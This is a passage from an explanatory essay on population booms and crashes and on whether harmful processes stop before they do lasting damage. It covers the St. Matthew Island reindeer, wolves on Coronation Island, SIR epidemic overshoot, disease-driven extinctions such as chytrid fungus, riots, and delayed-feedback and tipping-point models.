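| 1963 | 6,000 | Reindeer much lighter; hardly any lichen left for winter |
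| 1966 | 42 | Skeletons all over the island; no young animals |

Almost all the deaths seem to have come in the winter of 1963–64. The herd had grown by about 34 per cent a year until 1957, then by about 28 per cent a year until that winter.

By 1957 the reindeer had damaged the lichen, but they still weighed more than those in domestic herds, so their condition showed no sign of trouble. The herd then more than quadrupled. Klein cites an estimated safe maximum of 16 to 18 reindeer per square mile, or 2,050 to 2,300 on St. Matthew. If the herd grew by 28 per cent a year, it would have passed that level around 1959 and kept growing for another four years, to nearly three times the maximum. This probably understates the overshoot, since bare rock covers perhaps half the island.

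The survivors had plenty to eat, and the females weighed more in 1966 than females had in 1963. But Klein found only one male among the 42 reindeer, and it was probably infertile. His party shot ten of the animals for study, including the male. No calves had survived since the crash. The herd was too small to breed, and the last reindeer probably died in 1982.

### Hunger or weather

Klein blamed the crash on a combination of overgrazed lichen, competition among too many reindeer for what was left, the animals' poor condition going into winter, and exceptionally deep snow that covered the remaining food. The reindeer's bones contained no marrow fat, which showed that they had starved. He judged from the size of the unborn calves among the skeletons that the mothers had died in late February and March.

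In *St. Matthew Island reindeer crash revisited* (2005), Miller, Barry and Calvert argue that the weather would have killed the herd even if lichen had still been plentiful. They found a mistake in Klein's evidence that the herd was already struggling. He had reported that calves per 100 cows fell from 75 in 1957 to 60 in 1963. The figure of 75 appears to come from a small sample that he had earlier rejected as biased. His estimate for the whole herd in 1957 gives 60, so there was no fall.

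They also thought the crash on St. Matthew was too sudden for hunger alone to explain. On St. Paul, another Bering Sea island, an introduced reindeer herd peaked at a similar density in 1938 and took 12 years to dwindle almost to nothing. Sudden crashes can happen where food is not scarce. On Bathurst Island in the Canadian Arctic, Peary caribou, which belong to the same species as reindeer, declined by 30, 78 and 83 per cent in three successive winters of severe snow and ice. Their density before the decline was 0.18 per square kilometre, a hundredth of that on St. Matthew.

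The correction to the calf figures looks sound, and it removes one of Klein's main signs that growth was slowing. But it doesn't explain why adult females were 38 per cent lighter in 1963 than in 1957, and adult males 43 per cent lighter. Miller and colleagues reply that this loss only brought them down to the weight of mainland reindeer, which survive and breed.

Klein's best evidence that weather alone didn't cause the crash is that the reindeer on St. Paul came through the same winter well, although the snow there reached record depths too. St. Paul is farther south and milder, so the comparison isn't exact. Nobody measured the snow or ice on St. Matthew that winter.

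In 2009 Klein and two climatologists reconstructed the winter of 1963–64 from weather records. According to the Geophysical Institute's *Bitter weather may have wiped out reindeer*, they found that windstorms had been almost constant in February and March. They concluded that deep, crusted snow had kept the reindeer from food that was already depleted, which suggests that both the weather and the food shortage contributed to the die-off.

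If Miller and colleagues are right, the standard example of a population that starved after exhausting its food was mostly killed by a density-independent cause, as deer are in a forest fire. They expected hunger to reduce the herd eventually, but over several years and perhaps by much less than 99 per cent. On Klein's account, limiting feedback was a major cause of the crash, but an extreme winter was still needed to bring it about.

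Not all introduced reindeer populations crash. Klein reported that the population on the island of South Georgia had settled at about 4,000, and that those on two of the Aleutian Islands had apparently avoided any large die-off, although the records there were poor. Both places have milder winters than St. Matthew.

### What the reindeer left behind

The reindeer had ruined the lichen on St. Matthew Island before they died, whatever killed them. *Vegetation Recovery Patterns Following Overgrazing by Reindeer on St. Matthew Island* (Klein, 1987) compares the island's lichen in 1985, more than 20 years after the crash, with that on Hall Island, a small neighbouring island that reindeer never reached. St. Matthew had 35 grams of dry lichen per square metre, about 6 per cent of Hall Island's 550 grams. The figure is 8 per cent if the dead lichen on Hall Island is left out.

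The lichen that grew back on St. Matthew was also mainly of kinds less palatable to reindeer, while the species they prefer dominated the mats on Hall Island. Moss had taken over much of the bare soil. In Klein's test plots, moss cover rose from less than 1 per cent in 1957 to 35 per cent in 1985.

Klein and Shulski (2009) reported in *Lichen Recovery Following Heavy Grazing by Reindeer Delayed by Climate Warming* that by 2005, lichen on St. Matthew had reached only 12 per cent of the amount on Hall Island. They attributed part of the delay to a warmer, drier and less foggy climate. Full recovery would take about 60 years from 2005 if the amount kept doubling every 20 years, or nearly 300 years if it kept gaining six percentage points every 20 years.

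Estimates from another Alaskan island are just as wide. People removed the reindeer from Hagemeister Island in 1993, after the animals had overgrazed it. *Monitoring recovery of overgrazed lichen communities on Hagemeister Island, southwestern Alaska* estimates that the lichen could support grazing again after 34 to 41 years, but could take 71 to 400 years to recover fully. The reindeer there had not wiped out the kinds of lichen they prefer.

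Damage that heals in 300 years is, strictly speaking, reversible, but the repair could take more than ten times as long as the reindeer boom, which lasted 19 years. That leaves plenty of time for a second disturbance, such as the change in climate on St. Matthew, to interfere with the recovery.

### Wolves and deer on Coronation Island

Coronation Island, which covers 73 square kilometres in south-eastern Alaska, had deer but no wolves until 1960. The deer were numerous, small and hungry. On a similar island with wolves, deer aged four or more were 37 per cent heavier. Klein, in *The Introduction, Increase, and Demise of Wolves on Coronation Island, Alaska*, thought that food had long been the main limit on the number of deer on Coronation. Even with their numbers limited, the deer kept wearing down the plants.

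In October 1960 state biologists released two pairs of wolves to see what would happen. A fisherman shot both females the next summer, but at least one pup had already been born, and the biologists added another female in 1963. By 1964 there were at least 13 wolves, and people rarely saw a deer. Their number then fell to about ten wolves in August 1965, three in February 1966 and one in 1968.

Deer remains appeared in 97 per cent of the wolf droppings that biologists collected in 1965, in 53 per cent in February 1966 and in none in 1967. As the deer ran out, the wolves turned to seals, birds, mice and shellfish. Six of the 110 droppings from February 1966 contained only wolf remains. Less than a kilometre of water separated the wolves from islands with plenty of deer, but as far as anyone could tell, no wolf ever crossed it.

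This is a much clearer case of limiting feedback than St. Matthew. The wolves ate most of the deer and then starved, apart from the two that the fisherman shot. A few deer survived on steep ground and in dense cover, where wolves had difficulty catching them. The deer did not recover during the study, although only one wolf remained at the end. With fewer deer, the low-growing forest plants they like to eat increased by 63 per cent between 1963 and 1966.

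Strayer and colleagues suspect that islands and lakes are especially prone to booms and busts, because animals there can more easily exhaust their food and have more trouble leaving. Simberloff and Gibbons add that a population that crashes on a small island may never recover and may die out. Busts may therefore do the most lasting damage in the places where they are most likely.

### The Great Oxidation

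The reindeer could damage only one island, and the lichen on a nearby island survived. Cyanobacteria, which had no more of a plan than the reindeer, changed the air of the whole planet. These microbes use sunlight to grow and give off oxygen as waste. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had held almost none, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation.

The evidence for the rise in oxygen is strong. Older river sediments contain mineral grains that oxygen would have destroyed, and these grains become rare in later sediments. Sulphur in the older rocks also has a chemical signature that forms only when the air is almost free of oxygen. The oxygen level varied afterwards and may at first have fallen back for a while, but it has stayed far above its starting level for roughly the past two billion years.

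The growth of cyanobacteria did not create a limit that reversed its effects. Cyanobacteria can tolerate the oxygen they make, and they are still abundant. For a long time, iron in the sea and gases from volcanoes probably reacted with the oxygen about as fast as the microbes released it, so the air changed little. How long that lasted is uncertain, because estimates of when cyanobacteria first made oxygen differ by hundreds of millions of years.

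The mass extinction of microbes that popular accounts often describe is much less certain. Oxygen harms cells that have no defence against it, so many microbes probably died or lost their habitat. But microbes leave few fossils that anyone can tell apart, so nobody can count how many kinds disappeared. Others survived in mud and deep rock, where there is no oxygen, and some of their relatives now live in the guts of animals. The oxygen may also have set off a severe ice age by removing methane, which had kept the planet warm, though researchers dispute how well the dates match.

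The Great Oxidation, in which microbes added oxygen to the atmosphere, shows that an unplanned process can permanently change the planet that all known life depends on. It is a single case that took many millions of years, so it provides almost no evidence about how often such changes happen or whether one could happen quickly. It also harmed only some forms of life, and animals later came to depend on the oxygen.

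## Epidemics and riots: why they end, and when they end too late

On Coronation Island, nearly all the wolves died while a few deer were still alive. Infectious diseases depend on their hosts too, and in the simplest mathematical models the disease always disappears before the last host does. But some real diseases have helped wipe out species because they could keep spreading after their hosts became rare.

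### Why epidemics turn

The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 2, one case leads to two new ones, then four, then eight. In the simplest model, people who recover are immune, so as the disease spreads, more of an infected person's contacts are with people who can't catch it. Once half the population has caught it, each case leads to only one more, and the number of people infected at any one time starts to fall.

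The susceptible-infected-recovered (SIR) model, which dates from the 1920s, expresses this in equations. Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, write it as

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

S is the share of the population that can still catch the disease, I is the share infected now, and R is the share that has recovered. β sets how fast the disease passes between people, γ sets how fast they recover, and R0 is β divided by γ. In the second equation, I grows as long as βS is larger than γ, so the epidemic peaks when S falls to 1/R0, which is one half if R0 is 2.

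A shorter argument gives the share of people who catch the disease in the end, z. Each infected person has, on average, R0 contacts close enough to pass the disease on. If a share z of the population catches it at some point, that makes R0 × z such contacts for every person in the population. They fall at random, so some people have several and others have none. The chance of having none is exp(−R0z), and the people who have none are the ones who escape. Therefore

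z = 1 − exp(−R0z)

Because z is on both sides of the equation, we have to find it by trial and error. For an R0 of 2, a guess of 0.8 makes the right-hand side 0.798, and the solution is 0.797 to three decimal places.

About 80 per cent of people catch the disease, although the epidemic peaks when 50 per cent have caught it. The remaining 30 per cent, called the overshoot, is large because about 15 per cent of the population is infected at the peak. Each of them infects fewer than one other person on average, but so many chains of infection take a long time to die out.

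| R0 | Caught it by the peak | Caught it in the end | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 31% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 58% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 67% | 94% | 27% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 19% |

Nguyen and colleagues proved that the overshoot in this model cannot exceed 29.84 per cent of the population, a maximum it reaches when R0 is about 2.15. A more contagious disease infects more people in total, but most of them before the peak.

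They compared the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, a Brazilian city that did little to slow the disease. They put R0 there at about 2.3, for which the model gives an overshoot of 29 per cent. Antibody data suggested that 36 per cent of people had caught the virus when the wave peaked in late April 2020, and that another 30 per cent caught it by mid-August. That is close to the predicted overshoot, but the model also predicts that 57 per cent would have caught the virus by the peak and 86 per cent by the end, instead of 36 and 66. Something besides immunity, such as people avoiding one another, probably slowed the disease early, so the match in overshoot may be partly luck.

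*The Complex Interplay Between Risk Tolerance and the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (2024) adds this kind of caution to a similar model. If protective measures work perfectly and people respond much faster than the disease spreads, the overshoot disappears, but up to half the population can still catch a disease with an R0 of 2.

A disease can also persist after an epidemic ends. Before vaccination, measles returned every few years because children were born without immunity. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, count only two infectious diseases eradicated worldwide, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. Both ended through outside intervention, in which vaccination campaigns were central.

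### Why the simplest parasite disappears first

Infected animals stop infecting others whether they recover or die, so the outcome makes little difference to the spread of the disease. The final-size equation can therefore also show how many animals survive a disease that kills every animal it infects.

Suppose a pond holds 300 frogs, and an infected frog infects three others before it dies. With half as many frogs in the pond, an infected frog meets half as many others. At 100 frogs, each case leads to only one more, and below that the disease declines. Many more frogs still die after that point, because those already infected keep spreading the disease, but about 18 of the 300 never catch it and can breed once the last infected frog is dead.

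*Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* (De Castro and Bolker, 2005) reports that, in the simplest models, a parasite always goes extinct before its host if it lives on a single host species and its transmission depends on how dense the hosts are. "Parasite" here includes viruses and bacteria. A more recent review, *Pathogens and planetary change*, describes outbreaks of deadly diseases in wild animals as "often self-limiting" and unlikely to destroy a species unless other causes contribute.

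This explanation supports the reassuring view better than a list of epidemics that ended, because it identifies a limit, explains why the limit takes effect while some hosts are still alive, and doesn't require anyone to intervene. Large outbreaks in the wild often fit it. In 2015, during unusually warm and humid weather, a normally harmless bacterium killed 60 per cent of the world's saiga antelopes, and the species survived.

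However, this result holds only under the model's conditions, and biologists know of at least five ways real parasites fail to meet them.

### How a host can disappear first

A small population may have no survivors even if the model predicts some. If a disease kills every animal it infects and has an R0 of 10, about 45 animals in a million escape infection. In a population of 10,000, the expected number of survivors is about 0.45. Even a few survivors may then die in a storm or fail to find one another. This is one reason many of the extinctions linked to disease have happened on islands. The clearest case is *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail. Other causes had already eliminated it from the wild when a parasitic infection killed its last known members at London Zoo.

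A parasite that has a reservoir, meaning another host that sustains it, can survive even if its victims die out. Black rats reached Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean in 1899, and within a decade both native rat species had apparently died out. Black rats commonly carry a blood parasite called *Trypanosoma lewisi*. Researchers found genetic traces of such parasites in museum specimens of the native rats collected after the black rats arrived, but not in earlier ones. The black rats could keep spreading the parasite however few native rats were left. McCallum and colleagues consider this strong evidence that disease caused the extinctions, though nobody can now test how deadly the infection was. *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction* names reservoirs and small populations as the two factors that field researchers cite most often in such extinctions.

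In other cases, an infected animal meets about as many others in a sparse population as in a dense one. A sexually transmitted disease can spread this way, because animals seek out mates even when few are left. The Tasmanian devils' facial tumour, which spreads through bites, may do the same. Hosts may also move closer together as their numbers fall. Biologists call this transmission frequency-dependent, because it depends on the share of animals infected rather than on how many live in an area.

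The difference can determine whether any animals survive. Take again a disease that kills every animal it infects, with an R0 of 2 and no births during the outbreak. If contacts fall in proportion to density, 20 per cent of the animals escape infection. If each animal keeps meeting the same number of others, the infected make up a growing share of those it meets, and in the model none escape. But evidence that a frequency-dependent parasite has ever eliminated a real population is "elusive", according to *Species decline and extinction* (2010), a mathematical study of diseased populations.

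Parasites that survive outside a host can also keep spreading when hosts become scarce. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome in bats persists in the caves where they hibernate, so a bat can catch it even if very few other bats are left. Since 2006 it has eliminated several bat species from parts of North America. European bats appear to have lived with the same fungus for thousands of years.

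The last exception can occur with an ordinary parasite, because some animals need a minimum number of companions to find mates. Below that number, the population shrinks even without disease. If the pond needs at least 50 frogs to sustain its population, the 18 of 300 that escape the disease will die out too, after the parasite has gone. *Species decline and extinction* shows mathematically that a disease can eliminate its host in this way, even if transmission falls as hosts become rarer. The reindeer on St. Matthew Island had a similar problem after their crash, when too few were left to breed.

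### The amphibian chytrid fungus

The chytrid fungus, *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, infects the skin of frogs and other amphibians and can cause a fatal disease called chytridiomycosis. It probably came from the Korean peninsula and spread around the world through the amphibian trade during the past century. Biologists identified it only in 1998, after many frogs had disappeared.

The fungus meets several of the conditions for destroying a host. Some amphibians carry it without becoming ill and keep exposing more vulnerable species. *Reservoir frogs*, for example, describes robber frogs that carry the fungus on the Caribbean islands of Dominica and Montserrat. Infected animals also release spores into the water, where other frogs can pick them up later.

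Louca, Lampo and Doebeli (2014), in *Assessing host extinction risk following exposure to Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis*, simulated the spread of a fungus that infects frogs. They modelled adults and tadpoles in one body of water, usually for ten years, and varied the average life of a free spore from one day to about 1,000 days. Depending on the conditions, the fungus disappeared, the frogs disappeared or both persisted. Long-lived spores can cause extinction because they delay the drop in infections that would otherwise follow as frogs die. Spores released when the pond was crowded keep infecting frogs after most of the population has died. With a large enough outside source of spores, extinction became almost certain in the simulations.

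In the simulations, tadpoles that tolerate the infection could make extinction more likely by keeping the fungus alive, or less likely by maturing and replacing the adults that had died.

It is less clear whether transmission falls as the animals become rarer. Tompros, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency‐dependent transmission of Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans in eastern newts*, studied a related fungus that attacks salamanders and newts. They put infected and healthy newts together in tanks and found that transmission depended on the proportion of newts infected rather than on their density. Brannelly, Hunter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamics of Chytridiomycosis during the Breeding Season in an Australian Alpine Amphibian*, compared two wild populations of treefrogs, one 90 times as dense as the other. Infection was about 3.5 times as common at the denser site. If density caused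 the difference, its effect was much weaker than the simplest models assume, but two sites are too few to be sure.

### How many species the fungus has destroyed

Scheele, Pasmans and colleagues (2019), in *Amphibian fungal panzootic causes catastrophic and ongoing loss of biodiversity*, combined published records with the judgement of amphibian experts around the world. They concluded that chytrid disease had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, or 6.5 per cent of all known amphibian species. Ninety of these were confirmed or presumed extinct in the wild, and another 124 had lost more than 90 per cent of their individuals.

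Declines peaked in the 1980s, but many continue. Scheele and colleagues knew the recent trend for 292 of the surviving species, and 60 of these showed early signs of recovery. Most of these recoveries were small increases in individual populations. After a loss of more than 90 per cent, a typical species had less than a one in ten chance of recovering.

Lambert and 13 co-authors (2020) tried to reproduce these results from the published data and could not. Scheele's team had graded the evidence for each species, from expert opinion alone up to careful counts before and after the decline. When Lambert's group applied the same grading to the data table, more than half of the species changed grade, and many dropped to expert opinion alone. Scheele's team had given only 23 species the top grade, and Lambert's group could not clearly confirm that grade for more than three-quarters of them. They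 also objected that the original article's main text treated all 501 cases as equally well supported.

In a published reply, Scheele and colleagues called this reassessment narrow and incomplete, and repeated that the disease had affected at least 501 species. They had classified many species in retrospect, because the frogs had vanished before anyone knew about the fungus. The kind of record the critics wanted often can't exist for those species.

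The critique makes the figure of 501 much less certain, but it doesn't show that the true number is small. A missing record isn't evidence that something else killed the frogs, and Lambert's group accept that the disease has "irrefutably harmed amphibians". The count of extinctions could also fall, because biologists have rediscovered some harlequin frogs they had feared lost. But even a much smaller number would show that a disease doesn't always disappear before its host.

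Disease does not seem to be a common cause of extinction. McCallum and colleagues cite an earlier count that attributed 31 of 833 recorded extinctions of plants and animals, or about 4 per cent, to infectious disease. They think such counts are probably too low, since diseases are easy to overlook and often act together with other threats. McCallum (2012), in *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, adds that few extinctions can be firmly attributed to disease, but that firm evidence is extremely hard to gather afterwards. Such counts can't be used to estimate how often outbreaks end without an extinction, because they leave out the outbreaks that hosts survived.

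### Why parasites don't always become milder

Biologists think parasites face a trade-off. A parasite that multiplies faster inside its host usually spreads to more new hosts each day, but it also kills its host sooner and so has fewer days to spread. This idea replaced the belief, still popular, that parasites evolve to be mild because a parasite that kills its host loses the place it lives.

In an imaginary virus with three strains, the mildest infects 0.05 new hosts a day and its host lives for 40 days, so it causes two new infections per host. A harsher strain infects 0.2 a day for 20 days, causing four. The harshest infects 0.6 a day but kills its host in five days, causing three. Natural selection favours the middle strain because it causes the most new infections. That strain still kills every host, in 20 days rather than the mildest strain's 40.

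Australia released myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits. The original strain killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become the most common, because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to bite them and spread the virus. These strains still killed roughly 70 to 95 per cent of infected rabbits. As rabbits evolved resistance, some later strains became more deadly again.

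A less deadly strain can also kill more animals in total. A strain that kills 90 per cent of the animals it infects but has an R0 of only 1.2 kills about 28 per cent of the population. One that kills 50 per cent of those it infects but has an R0 of 4 kills about 49 per cent of the population.

The trade-off favours milder parasites only if the host's death reduces their chances to spread. The death matters little if the host dies long after passing on the infection. It also matters less if the parasite has a reservoir or can survive in water. The chytrid fungus has both, and Scheele and colleagues found that it has stayed highly dangerous. They think some of the recoveries may be due to frogs evolving resistance rather than the fungus becoming milder.

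A parasite strain that spreads faster now replaces its rivals even if every strain then runs out of hosts, because selection doesn't favour strains for leaving hosts to later generations. Boldin and Kisdi (2016) discuss an extreme possibility called evolutionary suicide, in which natural selection drives a population to extinction. A parasite could evolve until it destroys its host population and then itself. Under most of the conditions that theorists have studied, the collapse would be abrupt, so there might be no slow decline to warn of it.

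### Riots

Riots can also spread from person to person, as people see or hear of others rioting and join in. In October 2005, two teenagers died while hiding from the police in Clichy-sous-Bois, a poor suburb of Paris. The riots that followed spread across France and lasted about three weeks.

In 2018 Bonnasse-Gahot and colleagues fitted an SIR-type model to daily police records of the unrest. The model divided residents into those likely to join, those rioting and those who had finished, and used a single measure of local deprivation to set how many were likely to join. With only a few other parameters, it closely reproduced how the riots rose, spread and died down. It also showed a wave of rioting moving around Paris, even though the rioters mostly stayed in their own neighbourhoods. Being close to other riots mattered even though people everywhere could follow the news.

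The close fit supports the idea that rioting was contagious but doesn't explain why it stopped. In a model of this kind, people leave the riot at a steady rate, whether because they got tired, their parents kept them at home or the police arrested them. The curve could look the same whichever of these was most common. Car burnings peaked on the night of 6–7 November, before the government declared a state of emergency on the 8th, so the decree probably didn't cause the decline. But the police had arrested hundreds of people by then, and nobody knows how long the riots would have lasted without police action.

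Riots can also leave damage that lasts far longer than the violence. Hundreds of American cities had riots in the 1960s, and most of the riots ended within days. In 2007 the economists William Collins and Robert Margo used census data to follow house prices in cities from 1950 to 1980. During the 1960s, Black-owned homes in the cities with the most severe riots lost roughly 14 to 20 per cent of their value compared with Black-owned homes in otherwise similar cities. Prices recovered little or not at all in the 1970s.

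Riots might have been more likely in neighbourhoods that were already declining, so Collins and Margo also used differences in rainfall and in how cities were governed to isolate the effect of the riots. Rainfall mattered because many riots broke out in April 1968, after the murder of Martin Luther King, and rain kept some people off the streets. They again found that the riots had lowered the value of Black-owned homes.

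## Which conditions let damage outrun the limit

Some tumours stop growing while they are still harmless, but many kill the patient before they stop. Whether a harmful process reaches its limit before it does irreversible harm depends on several conditions, which people can often measure while the process is under way.

### Growth during a delay

Suppose the harm from some process doubles every three days, and limiting feedback stops the process 30 days after the harm has grown large enough to provoke a response. The harm doubles ten times in those 30 days, so it ends up 1,024 times as large. If the doubling time were halved to a day and a half, the harm would double 20 times, which would square that factor and make the harm about a million times as large.

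Doubling the delay has the same effect, because only the number of doublings matters. If the harm has size h when it provokes the feedback, doubles every D days and continues for another T days, its final size is

h × 2^(T/D)

The limit comes first if the harm done by the time it takes effect can still be repaired. Suppose the starting harm h is 1, the limit takes effect after 30 days, and the host can recover from any harm up to 5,000. If the harm doubles every three days, it stops at 1,024 and the host recovers. If it doubles every 1.5 days, it passes 5,000 after about 18 days, with 12 days of growth still to come.

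Making the host tougher adds surprisingly little time. A host that can withstand 1,000 times as much harm lasts only about ten doublings longer, which is 30 days against the slower process and 15 against the faster one. Shortening the delay from 30 days to 15 helps just as much against the faster process, because the process then grows about 1,000-fold during the delay instead of a million-fold.

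Uncertainty about the delay increases the expected harm. If the delay is equally likely to be 20 or 40 days, it averages 30 days, but the slower process grows about 100-fold in one case and 10,000-fold in the other. The average growth is about 5,200-fold, five times the growth over a delay of exactly 30 days.

Few real processes double steadily 20 times in a row. Most of the tumours Laird studied, for example, slowed from the start. The calculation therefore gives an upper bound for a process that never grows faster than it did at first, and the true figure may be far lower.

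### The logistic equation with a delay

Limiting feedback often slows growth gradually instead of stopping it all at once. Ecologists can represent feedback that is both gradual and late by adding a delay to the logistic equation:

dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − N(t − T)/K)

N(t) is the population now and N(t − T) is the population T days ago, so the bracket measures how much room was left T days ago rather than now. *Delay Differential Equations in Single Species Dynamics* (Ruan, 2006) traces the equation to the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson, who proposed it in 1948 with water fleas in mind. The number of eggs a flea produces depends on how much food there was when the eggs formed, and by the time they hatch, other fleas may have filled the space.

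In this equation a population keeps growing for exactly T days after it passes K. What happens next depends on rT, the growth rate multiplied by the delay. Ruan gives two boundary values for rT, 1/e (about 0.37) and π/2 (about 1.57). The table applies them to a population that grows at 0.5 per day when it has plenty of room, as in the first logistic example. The ratios in the last column come from numerical solutions of the equation.

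| rT | Delay | What the population does | Peak divided by trough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.37 | Under 18 hours | Rises smoothly to K | No swings |
| 0.37 to 1.57 | 18 hours to 3.1 days | Swings above and below K, less each time | Shrinks towards 1 |
| 1.6 | 3.2 days | Booms and crashes repeatedly | 2.6 |
| 2.0 | 4 days | Booms and crashes repeatedly | 42 |
| 2.5 | 5 days | Booms and crashes repeatedly | 2,930 |

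Adding less than two days of delay turns a mild cycle into a violent one. If K is 1,000 and the delay is five days, the population climbs to about 4,700 and then falls to one or two individuals. A real population that small would often die out. Strayer and colleagues note that a long enough lag can produce a single boom followed by extinction.

Growth levels off smoothly if the delay is shorter than about half a doubling time, and the booms and crashes keep repeating if it is longer than about 2.3 doubling times. In the opening illustration, the delay was ten doubling times, which in this equation would make the population first peak at about 377 times K. The peak is lower than 1,024 times K because the delayed feedback still slows the last few days of growth.

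The equation is only a rough guide to real animals. The entomologist Alexander Nicholson kept Australian sheep blowflies in his laboratory for nearly two years, and their numbers rose and fell every 35 to 40 days. According to Ruan, the equation needs a delay of about nine days to reproduce a 40-day cycle, but the flies took about 15 days to mature. A later equation, which separates births from deaths, fits the data with the correct delay. In some other models, a delay doesn't cause cycles.

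The exact boundaries therefore vary from one model to another, but *Time‐Delay Versus Stability in Population Models with Two and Three Trophic Levels* (May, 1973) states a general result for any "biological or other system". Feedback that would otherwise steady the system makes it unstable if the lag is long compared with the system's natural timescale.

### Why a weak but immediate limit helps

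Many processes face more than one limit, and some limits act sooner than others. Suppose a share s of the limiting feedback acts at once and the rest acts after a delay. The equation becomes

dN/dt = rN(t)(1 − sN(t)/K − (1 − s)N(t − T)/K)

Ruan shows that if more than half of the feedback is immediate, the population settles at K however long the delay is.

Even a small share of immediate feedback can greatly lower the peak, so a weak limit that acts early can prevent more damage than a strong one that acts late. If a share s of the feedback is immediate, that part alone stops growth once the population reaches K/s. With a tenth of the feedback immediate, a population that starts below ten times K can never exceed that level. In the 30-day illustration, the population would otherwise peak at 377 times K.

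Similarly, in May's models, under conditions he describes as common in nature, plants and the animals that eat them are unstable by themselves but stable with predators. This supports the reassuring view, because a process may face a fast limit that nobody has noticed. But the fast limit has to grow with the process, because a fixed number of predators, each of which can eat only so much, will hardly slow a very large herd.

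### Growth that uses up the carrying capacity

So far K has stayed the same whatever the population did. Watt, Jovanoski and colleagues, in *Application of a delayed logistic equation to a reindeer population*, study a model in which the population destroys its own carrying capacity:

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K)

dK/dt = −bN

Here a is the growth rate when there is plenty of room, and b is the carrying capacity that each individual destroys in a year. Fitting the model to reindeer on St. George, another Bering Sea island, gave a b of about 0.084. At that rate, one reindeer takes about 12 years to destroy the lichen that would have supported another.

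The population in this model never settles at a sustainable level, because none exists above zero. With the fitted values, the herd ends up about 22 per cent above the island's carrying capacity, and both then shrink by about 10 per cent a year. When Watt and colleagues added a delay to the model, the best-fitting delay was about two years, close to the time a reindeer needs for gestation and maturing. The model then matched the real herd's peak and later swings much better.

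Watt and colleagues assumed that lichen doesn't regrow, which they call the more serious of their assumptions. With regrowth, a population can last if it stays small enough. Suppose a worn pasture can feed 1,000 animals and regains enough grass each year to feed another 50. Suppose also that every ten animals destroy enough grass each year to feed one. A herd of 400 then destroys enough to feed 40, which is less than the pasture regains, so the pasture improves. A herd of 600 destroys enough to feed 60, so the pasture slowly gets worse.

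The 600 animals still have plenty to eat, since the pasture can feed 1,000. The lasting damage therefore starts long before hunger limits the herd. Someone could detect it by comparing the yearly loss of grass with its regrowth, but not by watching only the animals.

### Selection that ends in extinction

A process that copies itself with variations can also change as it grows. Natural selection can drive populations to extinction, and this "evolutionary suicide" can happen in species other than parasites. Gyllenberg and Parvinen (2001) showed in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for evolutionary suicide* that it can happen even in simple models that ignore individuals' ages and locations. Selection favours traits that help an individual do better than its neighbours, even if the whole population does worse once every member has them.

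Vitale and Kisdi (2018) discuss an example by Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams, in which a fixed number of predators hunt a prey species. Each predator can eat only a limited number of animals. Suppose they eat about 100 a year in total. Each animal's chance of being eaten that year is then about 10 per cent if there are 1,000 prey and 20 per cent if there are 500.

An animal that spends more time hiding and less time feeding has fewer young but is more likely to survive. If the added safety outweighs the lost young, timid animals gradually replace bold ones. The population then has fewer births and shrinks, which puts each remaining animal in greater danger and makes hiding even more worthwhile. Eventually there are too few births to replace the animals that die.

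Gyllenberg explains that the population stays fairly large while a trait slowly changes, then drops abruptly to zero when the trait reaches a value at which no steady population is possible. He writes that evolutionary suicide always involves such a sudden collapse, but Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, later found an exception among diseases whose spread depends on the share of hosts infected.

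Most of the evidence for evolutionary suicide comes from mathematical models. Parvinen (2005), in *Evolutionary suicide*, offers it as an alternative to the usual explanation of extinctions, that a species fails to adapt when its environment changes. Once a species is extinct, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Gyllenberg and Parvinen proved that evolutionary suicide can't happen in one class of models that track the ages of individuals.

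Evolutionary suicide limits harm without outside help if the population that dies out is the one doing the harm. But its timing doesn't depend on how much damage the host can bear. The population may stay large, and keep doing harm at nearly the full rate, until shortly before it collapses. Selection can also make a harmful process grow faster, as it seems to do in some brain metastases.

### Crossing a tipping point and coming back

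A host can sometimes pass a dangerous threshold and still recover. At a tipping point, a little more pressure on a system lets its own feedback carry it into a very different state. The Indian summer monsoon may have one. The land is warmer than the ocean, so moist winds blow inland and bring rain. Forming rain releases heat, which strengthens the winds. In a simple model, the monsoon shuts down if haze over the region reflects too much sunlight. But the shutdown takes years, so the monsoon survives if the haze clears soon enough.

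Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, calculated how soon is soon enough. A system escapes tipping if, approximately,

d × R × t² ≤ 16

R is how far the pressure goes past the threshold at its peak, t is how long it stays past the threshold, and d describes how fast the system reacts. Squaring the rate at which the system recovers from small disturbances, then dividing by the remaining distance to the threshold, gives a value that approaches d as the system nears the threshold. Because t is squared, a crossing that goes four times as far has to end in half the time.

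In the monsoon model, the region now reflects 47 per cent of sunlight, and the threshold is about 53 per cent. If we measure time in decades, d is about 318. If the share peaks half a percentage point above the threshold, R is 0.005 and the formula gives a limit of about 32 years. If it peaks two points above, the limit is about 16 years. When Ritchie and colleagues ran the model directly, they got about 30 and 15 years.

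A limit that reacts slowly lets the process grow too large, but a host that reacts slowly can survive a threshold crossing that would ruin a faster one. If one host recovers from small disturbances half as fast as another at the same distance from the threshold, its d is a quarter as large and it can survive a crossing that lasts twice as long.

Under the formula, a crash may also be better for the host than a plateau. If a harmful process stops growing but stays even slightly above the threshold, the host in the model will eventually tip. A process that rises higher and then collapses may fall back below the threshold before the host tips. Once the host has tipped, reducing the pressure to just below the threshold usually won't restore it. Strayer and colleagues warn that the effects of an invasive species can similarly lag behind its numbers or be irreversible.

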